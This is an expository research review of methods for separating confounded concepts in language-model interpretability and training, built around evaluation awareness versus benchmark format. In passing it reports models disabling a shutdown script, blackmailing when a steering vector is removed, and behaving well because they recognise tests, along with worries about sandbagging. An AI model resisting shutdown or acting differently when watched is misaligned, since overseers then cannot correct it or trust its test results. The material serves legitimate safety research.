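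Goyal and colleagues conclude that the assumption suits naturally occurring data, but the case study only weakly supports this. The training objective rewards differences that line up with the axes, so such differences would tend to appear even if the assumption were false. They named the axes by looking at where the three kinds of prompt fall on a plot. Those prompts come from different datasets, so the "topic" axis could also reflect their style or length. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the true concepts in this case and cannot verify the assumption.

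### Doing without linearity

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) show what a researcher needs to identify concepts without assuming that they act linearly. They use labelled classes, such as pictures of sharks and turtles. A shark is a predator with a sleek body, a turtle has a shell, and both live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to sharks from those of turtles, but it does not separate "predator" from "sleek body".

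They require structural diversity to recover every class-related concept individually. For each concept, there must be a set of classes in which exactly one class involves it and the others together involve all the remaining concepts. If all dog breeds shared features such as barking and fur, the breeds would not meet this condition.

If a researcher has benchmark files, which involve both evaluation and benchmark format, and chat logs, which involve neither, the data don't separate the two concepts. Adding exam questions that students paste into a chat would introduce a class that involves the format but not evaluation. Evaluation would then meet the condition, because the benchmark files involve it and the exam questions involve format, the only other concept. Format would not meet the condition until the researcher added evaluations in another format.

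The proof does not assume linearity, but it does require concepts to vary smoothly and be independent of one another once the class is known. The researcher also needs the class labels and must defend the claim about which concepts each class involves. Zheng and colleagues can still separate some concepts when the full condition fails, which helps when only part of a dataset is badly confounded.

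### When a concept has no label

A researcher who labels evaluation but never thinks of format may misattribute the model's behaviour without noticing. If caution depends additively on both, with effects β for evaluation and γ for format, comparing the original 1,000 prompts without accounting for format gives an estimate of β + 0.98γ, just as the steering vector computed from them was *a* + 0.98*b*.

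The methods above differ in how they treat an unlabelled concept that sometimes varies separately from the named one, but none of them can distinguish the two concepts if they never vary separately.

| Method | Unlabelled concept sometimes varies separately | Unlabelled concept always accompanies the named one |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage adjustment | The network can learn it from the text and adjust for it | The estimate can include its effect |
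| Isolated effects | The bias depends on how well the summary captures it | The estimate includes its effect if the summary omits it, and overlap fails if the summary captures it |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | It can get its own direction, which the researcher must then interpret | It shares a direction with the named concept, or the two directions remain mixed |
| Causal differentiating concepts | It can get its own dimension if changing it alone separates two groups of behaviour | One dimension stands for both |
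| Comparison of classes | It can be recovered if the classes are diverse enough | It stays grouped with the named concept |

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, propose a way to account for unlabelled concepts in explanations that treat a model's output as a weighted sum of concepts. They take a numerical representation of each text and remove everything the labelled concepts can predict linearly. They then derive "pseudo-concepts" from what is left and add them to the weighted sum in place of the unlabelled concepts.

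Gao and Chen tried this on the restaurant reviews in CEBaB by hiding one or two of the four labelled concepts. With BERT as the model under study and one concept hidden, their method's average error was 0.99, compared with 1.10 for a regression on the remaining labels. With two concepts hidden, the errors were 1.02 and 1.29. They interpret the improvement as reduced bias from unlabelled concepts.

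The algebra suggests another explanation. In a least-squares regression, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones does not change the existing weights. Pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts by construction, so they cannot remove γ from the weight on evaluation. However, they can improve the prediction for each review. Gao and Chen estimate an effect by subtracting the model's actual output from the predicted output after a change, so better predictions make the estimate more accurate even if the weights are as biased as before.

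## The view that reliable prediction and control are enough

Gao and Chen's method can improve predictions without removing bias, and for some purposes better predictions are enough. A company that wants to catch misuse, for instance, doesn't need to know exactly which concept its detector responds to, as long as the detector works.

Neel Nanda and colleagues defend this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team, which tries to explain why models behave as they do, had given up its earlier ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now wants projects to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is one on which researchers can measure progress today, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current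 model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt, and moving to complicated ones only when those fail.

### Success without full understanding

Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a tool can be very effective even when researchers' understanding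 of the model is highly incomplete.

What the 8 per cent means depends on what the vector contained. If it included concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they call it an important confounder to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike the chosen vector, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Vectors that were equally effective at stopping these remarks therefore had different effects on blackmail. A researcher who had stopped at the first vector that silenced the remarks might have decided that the model was well behaved.

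A simpler project needed no access to activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a statement that shutdown overrode everything else. Gemini then always complied. This is good evidence about Gemini, because the researchers predicted the effect of a specific change and then made it. The result did not fully carry over to other models, as the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the added statement.

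### When a detector of the wrong concept is good enough

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to keep its own tests out of its usage statistics. One program writes the tests, nearly always in benchmark format, which customers seldom use. A detector that checks only the format is 99 per cent accurate, which is enough for this purpose. The developer is not going to change the format of anything, so it doesn't need to know what would happen to an evaluation without the benchmark format. A reliable correlation is enough for prediction, which is the lowest rung of Joshi and colleagues' ladder.

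A similar argument supports steering. A developer can measure how a steering vector changes the model's behaviour on the prompts that matter, whichever concepts the vector contains. If the concepts of evaluation and benchmark format always occur together, a vector that removes both may reduce caution just as well as one that removes only the concept of evaluation.

Google DeepMind calls this type of work applied interpretability and gives monitoring present-day misuse as an example. In applied work, the task is the real objective, whereas a proxy task stands in for something researchers cannot yet study. The distinction matters here because researchers have to use a proxy task to learn about cases they did not measure.

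### The reply from causal inference

Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration. They argue, however, that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target.

On the running example, "this detector recognises evaluations" and "this detector recognises benchmark format" both predict a score of at least 99 per cent. They disagree completely about a test set made up only of the rare combinations:

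| What the detector recognises | Original 1,000 prompts | Equal numbers of all four combinations | Rare combinations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benchmark format | 99% | 50% | 0% |

The format detector labels every casual evaluation as ordinary use and every pasted exam question as an evaluation, so it gets every rare case wrong. Its overall accuracy is 1 − m, where m is the share of prompts with only one of the two properties. In the original data, m is 0.01.

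Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They tell researchers to ask what happens when they "test on a different distribution". A pragmatist who follows this advice would build the test set of rare combinations and discard the format detector, without proving any theorem about identifiability. The two sides are closer than they may appear, because Joshi and colleagues require evidence that excludes the explanations that would fail on the target, and a well-chosen proxy task can provide it.

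Nanda and colleagues still differ from Joshi and colleagues over how a researcher should discover which explanations to exclude. Testing on other data works if somebody thinks of the right data. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues present this as something they learned from proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues consider similar failures predictable, because the training data had not determined which features should carry over. Under their approach, the researcher would check beforehand whether the concepts vary separately, which works only for concepts the researcher has labelled.

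What people with this view require also depends on the task. Steering may need only the group of directions that related concepts share, while editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires separating the individual elements of that group. They would call a vector that reliably changes caution a "control handle". They would want further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of prompt, before agreeing that the model represents evaluation along that direction.

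Nanda and colleagues describe a project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang fine-tuned models on data where every example contained a misleading cue. The aim was to stop the models from learning the cue without altering the data. Their eventual method removed the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. This shows that a combination missing from the training data need not determine what a model learns. But, as with the fish recipes, we can tell whether such a method has worked only by testing it on cases that break the pattern.

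In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh distinguishes understanding a model from improving a safety metric, and worries that researchers may stop asking what they have learned about the model if only the metric determines which projects continue. Yogesh's example is a method from Anthropic that trains a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic warned that the describing model could infer things that the activations do not contain, so a monitor built on it might report thoughts that the monitored model never had. The post offers no evidence that the pragmatic approach has displaced understanding in practice. Still, researchers who see a 99 per cent score may well end a project before they build the harder test.

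### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on behaviour can never show that it is the unique direction for a concept. Their proof concerns logits, the scores from which a model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Let h be the activations at one layer, v the steering vector and α the strength of steering. For small changes,

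logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv,

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each activation changes slightly. As in Grant and colleagues' account of harmless changes, a researcher can add any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 without changing the logits, to a first approximation. Such vectors make up the null space of J. For example, if later layers use only the first two of three activations, steering with (1, 2, 0) and steering with (1, 2, 5) have the same effect.

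The algebra is correct, but J varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must be in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how many directions the activations vary in across 200 prompts, not how many directions meet this condition. With 200 prompts, that number cannot exceed 199, even if later layers use all 4,096 directions in the larger of their two models.

Their experiments tested five traits in the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added a random direction perpendicular to this vector and used classifiers to compare how strongly the trait appeared in the outputs. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible.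 With ten random directions per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each steering vector with one found instead by principal component analysis, which picks the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d was never above 0.26. The pair at −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, had a d of 0.19. They conclude that very different vectors can be behaviourally equivalent.

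### Whether the vectors did anything

Two vectors also produce the same trait scores if neither affects the trait. None of the tables compares scores with and without steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores at strengths from 0 to 3 and emphasise that the curves for the original and altered vectors nearly coincide, but two flat curves would also coincide. Sampling noise also makes a small d hard to interpret. With 100 independent outputs in each group, the absolute value of d would average about 0.11 by chance even if the two treatments were identical.

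The sentiment pair is the most doubtful case. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the procedure could equally have returned the opposite of the second vector, which has a cosine similarity of +0.54 with the original instead of −0.54. If the original vector makes the output more positive, the second vector and its opposite cannot both do the same, at least while effects are roughly linear. If the two vectors have equal length and their effects add, the second can match the original only if its perpendicular part lies along a direction about 1.8 times as powerful as the original. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that both vectors steer weakly.

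The random directions also changed the model's output. Adding one moved the logits between 54 and 105 per cent as far as steering did, whereas a direction in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the extra direction to turbulence in a steady wind, because it changes the output without pushing the trait consistently one way. This is plausible, but it means that the experiment tested whether a trait score is sensitive to an unrelated change, not whether the null-space argument holds. In a further experiment with several kinds of prompt, even the trait scores were not always close, and some values of d reached about 0.7.

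### Two concepts are different from one concept and an idle direction

Suppose that the experiments had worked perfectly. They would still say little about confounded concepts. Let *a* and *b* again be the shifts in activations for evaluation and benchmark format, and let *n* be a direction that all later layers ignore. Steering with *a* and steering with *a* + *n* give the same output on every prompt. No behavioural test can separate them, and for someone who wants only to control the model, there is no reason to try. (The difference could matter to a probe, which reads activations directly.)

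Steering with *a* and steering with *a* + *b* can give different outputs whenever the model responds to format. They look alike only if the researcher's prompts or measurements fail to reveal that response. More data helps here, and a few well-chosen prompts may be enough. Adding random directions is a poor test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and any given concept is about 1/64, so a random addition almost never contains much of another concept. A better experiment would add the format vector to the evaluation vector and check whether the behaviour changes.

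Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation they found as representational and not functional, which a pragmatist can accept. Their argument is a problem for someone who claims to have found *the* evaluation direction, but it is no reason to distrust a vector whose effects have been measured in the setting where it will be used.

### Whether the concepts will stay together in use

The format detector is safe to use as long as tests keep their format and users rarely write in it. If students start pasting in exam questions, and the number of ordinary prompts in benchmark format rises from 5 to 200 while the other cells stay the same, 29 per cent of the prompts that the detector removes will come from real users. The unchanged detector would still score 99 per cent if the original test were repeated.

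A developer can check for this by labelling a random sample of prompts from actual use. If none of 300 prompts has just one of the two properties, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that such prompts make up less than 1 per cent of actual use. This result holds only until the users, the product or the test-writing program changes. The check is least reassuring for misuse, because people who want to avoid detection have a reason to separate the harmful request from whatever usually accompanies it.

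Nanda and colleagues chose their approach mainly with future models in mind, which they expect to differ in many ways from today's. They therefore need a reason to think that the concepts will still occur together, or a test on cases where the concepts occur separately. Evaluation awareness is a hard case because developers are trying to make tests resemble ordinary use, and as they succeed, evaluations without a benchmark format become more common.

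## How much overlap is enough in experiments

Enough evaluations without a benchmark format would separate the two concepts. Several groups have tested how many are enough by varying how often two concepts occur together and keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Their results range from one mixed case, where one concept occurs without the other, in 100,000 to about a quarter of the data.

### Reward models and latent positivity

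Developers who train a reward model on pairs of answers usually assume that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each prompt with its two answers as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Ordinary positivity would then require every possible combination of texts to have some chance of appearing, which is hopeless. They assume instead that the reward depends on a text only through a limited set of latent features. Some features come from the prompt alone, such as its topic (Zˣ). Others depend on the answer, such as its correctness or length (Z for one answer and Z′ for the other). Latent positivity is the condition that

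0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1

for every combination of values. No text has to recur, but every combination of features must be possible. If there is also no unmeasured confounding, the expected preference between two new answers equals the average preference between observed answers with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect some combinations to be rare in practice. Complete answers, for example, are seldom succinct.

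They tested how much this matters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They defined a reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and labelled the answer with the higher reward as preferred. The reward model received these labels and a numerical representation of each text from the language model Llama-3-8B, but not the scores.

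In one experiment, researchers drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs of answers. The sets differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on "conflicting" pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

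| Training correlation | Conflicting pairs in training (approx.) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The approximate shares follow from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is exact for normally distributed differences.)

A developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would see a loss of less than two points and miss the 6.7-point loss on conflicting pairs, which is nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across the whole dataset, so using UltraFeedback unmodified would give results close to the third row, where the model loses a third of that advantage.

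The gap between the two accuracy columns is already 4.8 points when the correlation is zero, so part of it does not come from training. That part probably arises because the two leads in a conflicting pair partly cancel, which makes the better answer harder to pick. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes a similar effect in text classification. Balancing the data works for accompanying features that are irrelevant to the label, but it does not make performance independent of a feature that the label partly depends on, such as the word "not" in a film review. Full overlap therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy everywhere.

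Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical problem, not a failure of identifiability, because conflicting pairs never disappear and infinite data would resolve the ambiguity. This is right in principle, but they did not vary the sample size, so nobody knows how much data would be enough. Ordinary variance inflation also seems too weak to explain the decline. At a correlation of 0.9, 15,000 pairs give about as much information as 2,850 uncorrelated ones, which is plenty for estimating two weights if the scores are known. The reward model had to learn from the texts which properties to score, which is harder, and a blend of truthfulness and instruction-following would have worked well on most of its training pairs.

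### When the judge's aim and the prompt coincide

In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed overlap completely. They used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset with two parts. In one, people wrote requests for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was more harmless. The judge's objective and the type of prompt therefore always match. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the mismatched cases, such as which answer to a request for help was more harmless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 pairs in which between 50 and 100 per cent of the cases matched.

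The experiments compared three designs. The base model receives the objective as an extra input. The multihead model computes one representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring unit for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that is trained to predict the objective from the representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail, in order to remove information about the type of prompt.

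| Matching cases in training | Mismatched pairs | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The last three columns give accuracy on mismatched test cases. With no mismatched pairs in training, every design scores below 55 per cent, and the adversarial model, otherwise the best, scores lowest. When trained on 6,000 mismatched pairs, the adversarial model beats the base model trained on 15,000. A better method can therefore make up for scarce overlap, though in these experiments it did not help when there was no overlap at all.

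The base model's accuracy on matching test cases rises with more confounding, from 60.9 per cent when half the training cases match to 64.1 per cent when all of them do. A developer who tested only on matching cases would therefore choose the training data that separate the two concepts least. The synthetic labels weaken the experiment, because accuracy on mismatched cases measures agreement with generated judgements rather than with people's.

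### Finding correlated concepts in activations

Researchers who look for concepts inside a trained model face the same difficulty if the concepts tend to occur together in the sentences they search with. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled this correlation by generating sentences at random from a grammar they wrote. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences, labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In the main experiment, they correlated positive sentiment with the science domain by including more sentences that had both.

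They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. To score a method, they found the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept value, such as "science", in the training sentences. They then measured that feature's correlation with the value on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent, and averaged the results.

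Probes did best by a wide margin. Their scores held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 but had dropped sharply by 0.9. Mueller and colleagues tested no values in between, so the drop could begin anywhere in that range. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between sentences, scored lower but stayed steady up to 1.0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best architecture, a researcher may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

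The result at a correlation of 1.0 is puzzling, because the paper also says that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without assumptions. The result makes more sense once we work out what can still vary.

### What a correlation of 1.0 leaves free

Four domains and three sentiments make twelve pairings. If "science" and "positive" have a correlation of exactly 1, every science sentence is positive and every positive sentence is about science. Five pairings are then missing: neutral science, negative science, and positive sentences in each of the other three domains. The seven that remain are positive science and both neutral and negative sentences in news, fantasy and "other". Voice and tense still vary freely.

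However, Mueller and colleagues also say that they sampled sentiment uniformly outside science, which would make a third of the news sentences positive and keep the correlation between science and positive sentiment below 1. If all science sentences are positive and science makes up a share s of the data, the correlation is √(2s/(1 + 2s)), which is 0.58 when s is a quarter and stays below 0.82 for any s. Either they removed positive sentences from the other domains to reach 1.0, or their "1.0" means only that all science sentences are positive.

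Suppose every science sentence in the data is positive. If some news sentences are also positive, a researcher can compare them with neutral news to find how positive sentiment shifts the activations. Subtracting that shift from the difference in activations between positive science and neutral news leaves the shift from news to science, as long as the two shifts add. If positive sentences occur only in science, the two shifts always occur together and a researcher cannot separate them.

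The average score would also fall very little if a single feature represented two values equally. Each of the four concepts counts for a quarter of the average, so "science" counts for a sixteenth and "positive" for a twelfth. Suppose every feature were perfect except one that responded equally to science and to positive sentiment. On the test sentences, its correlation would be 0.68 with "science" and 0.74 with "positive", and the average would fall only from 1 to 0.96. Mueller and colleagues plot the two values separately as well, but their statement about 1.0 concerns the average.

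Their repeat of the experiment with past tense and passive voice is a better test. These concepts have only two values each, so a correlation of 1 makes their labels identical, and a shared feature would lower a perfect average to 0.85. They describe the results as largely consistent with the main experiment, and probes again dropped sharply from 0.9.

Some real separation may remain at 1.0 for another reason. The grammar usually chooses among more than ten words for each slot, so the particular science words and praise words vary even when the labels stay the same. The language models' own training data also included many examples of science without praise. An autoencoder could learn such differences from the activations, but the researcher's labels would not show which feature represented which concept.

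### Steering one concept and moving others

Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by setting the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest natural activation. They measured the change in every value with a probe on the model's last layer. They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of all other concepts.

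Sparse shift autoencoder features had an average selectivity of 0.29 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma when the training correlation was only 0.1. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the other values together moved more than three times as far as the target. There are seven to nine other values, so each moved, on average, roughly two fifths as far as the target. The best average, 0.84, came from another type of autoencoder in Pythia.

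Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make steering worse, and average selectivity rose in four of the six combinations of model and autoencoder. Ample overlap in the sentences used to find a feature therefore does not ensure that the feature controls only one concept. Some of the side effects may have occurred because steering set activations to five times their natural maximum. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects were at least predictable.

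One sample output suggests that complete correlation did affect steering. Mueller and colleagues steered Pythia towards positive sentiment with an autoencoder from the 1.0 condition, and the model began to write about a material in an air-conditioning system. A feature that mixed positive sentiment with science would have this effect, but a single output is weak evidence.

### The coin at the end of the level

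An early case of two concepts that always coincide comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which the character starts at the far left of each level and the only reward is a coin at the far right. An agent that has learned to seek the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach the end of the level.

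Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

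"The end of the level" also covered more than one concept. The agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right", while the critic's predictions fitted "reach the wall". Nobody could have distinguished these two concepts using the training levels either.

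Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced the error, and doing it in more levels helped further. A maze task required more variation. They trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner and enlarged the region where the cheese could be, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

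Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed CoinRun's coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level, so that it was usually a little way from its standard position and never far from it. The trained agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. Small displacements were enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, where the goal was also moved only a short way from its usual spot during training. The two tasks differ in so many ways that the reason is hard to guess.

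### Why 2 per cent is not a general rule

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2 per cent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze tasks and varied the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. They tested shares from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Under standard training, the agent needed a share of about 10 per cent to learn the true goal in two of the tasks and about 1 per cent in the third.

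They also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the substitute. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α ≤ ε, then it can stop at this one. The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it will. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar result for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals.

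As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that favours levels with high regret instead of sampling levels at random. Regret is high when the agent falls far short of the best achievable reward. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method samples those levels more often. In the task with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible version worked in all three tasks with as little as 0.001 per cent.

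The researchers gave that version the exact best score for every level, which few real projects would have. When it had to estimate the best scores, it did worse than standard training in the most complex task. With no distinguishing levels to select, the method could succeed only when the researchers let it edit levels in ways that created the missing combination.

### What agents do with no overlap at all

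A paper also called *CoinRun* (2023) tried an intermediate kind of data. Its agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right, then on levels with the coin elsewhere and no information about rewards. The paper reports that the agent went for the coin. The new levels could show that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which one had earned the reward, so the preference for the coin must come from the method's assumptions.

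Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether it is at least possible to predict which of two inseparable features an agent will follow. Each agent learned to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained on a different object. The researchers gave each finished agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, most of which it had never seen.

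For about 90 per cent of the pairs held out from the fit, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history with a simple model of a few changing quantities.

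Another way to get around missing overlap is to test many similar agents on the missing combinations. One agent's training data could not separate colour from shape, but these tests revealed a pattern that carried over to other agents. The pattern may not extend far. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape.

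### Comparing the thresholds

Part of the disagreement about how much overlap is enough comes from the use of different scales. For two yes-or-no concepts that are each present half the time, a correlation of r means that a share (1 − r)/2 of the cases is mixed. So the correlation of 0.5 at which probes still worked corresponds to 25 per cent mixed cases, 0.9 to 5 per cent, and the 0.98 in the running example to 1 per cent. In the helpful and harmless data, 90 per cent matching cases correspond to a correlation of only 0.8.

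The results also differ when overlap is measured by the number of cases. About 2,000 levels with moved coins greatly changed the CoinRun agent, whereas 3,000 mismatched pairs improved the base reward model by one point. The CoinRun agent gets a clear reward from a coin and can play the same level many times, while a preference label carries much less information. Even on matching cases, the best reward model was right less than 70 per cent of the time. In these studies, the training method affects how much overlap is needed more than sample size does. In the maze tasks, it moved the threshold by a factor of at least 1,000.

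How much overlap is enough also depends on whether the prompts are used to train a model or to test it. Suppose a developer trains a model to be cautious on exactly the evaluations in the running example. A model that responds only to benchmark format gets just the ten mixed prompts wrong, so training that tolerates a 1 per cent error rate may well produce it. Ten prompts can therefore be too few to teach a model the right concept, but testing on them can still be enough to reveal that it has learned the wrong one.

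## Evaluation awareness and the format of tests

The running example comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Most of that research has used no mixed prompts, because the evaluations came from benchmarks and the ordinary prompts from chat logs.

The ability matters because developers judge whether a model is safe largely by testing it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) worry that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging) or behave well only while being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models in simulated scenarios where a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to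 sabotage safety research. UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage by two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real usage data when asked to, so it could not rule out that they were behaving well because they had recognised the test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness from "evaluation invariance", which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model is fully aware but also fully invariant, its test results would still predict what it does in use. Showing that a model recognises evaluation, and not just the usual layout of tests, therefore doesn't by itself show that this recognition changes what the model does.

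### What asking and probing have found

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise tests is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models classify transcripts as tests or real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports the result as an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the cues included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. This shows that the models can make the distinction, but a model that answers correctly when asked may never raise the question unprompted, because asking also introduces the idea of a test.

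Nguyen and colleagues turned to probes to avoid this problem. They trained 480 of them on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets. The probe that generalised best to other data came from a very simple dataset. In their example, the model is asked whether it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the lettered options "Yes" and "No". The two versions of each item differ only in the answer, and the probe is the average difference in activations between them. Both versions therefore have the same format, which is an advantage over comparing benchmarks with chat. But "Yes" is the answer that indicates a test in the example, so unless other items reverse this, the probe could also pick up agreement.

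On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, this probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. These baselines are too crude to support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation and does not exploit spurious correlations, because neither prompt length nor a count of special characters can identify an exam question. Nguyen and colleagues themselves noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe misclassified some users' maths questions as tests. Those questions are a naturally occurring version of a rare cell in the running example, ordinary use in benchmark format.

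They also applied the probe to four datasets for testing deception. It classified 37 to 100 per cent of the prompts as tests, depending on the dataset. They take this as a sign that the model represents such tests as artificial. In two of the datasets, though, conversations with a deceptive reply tended to get more test-like scores than those with an honest one. Deception may be a sign of a test, since testers often write about it, or the probe may respond to deception directly.

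Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained probes on open-weight models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness, measured this way, grows with model size according to a power law. The trend does not help establish what the probes detect, because a probe that relied on prompt layout would also improve with size if larger models represented layout more distinctly.

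### Devbunova's four datasets

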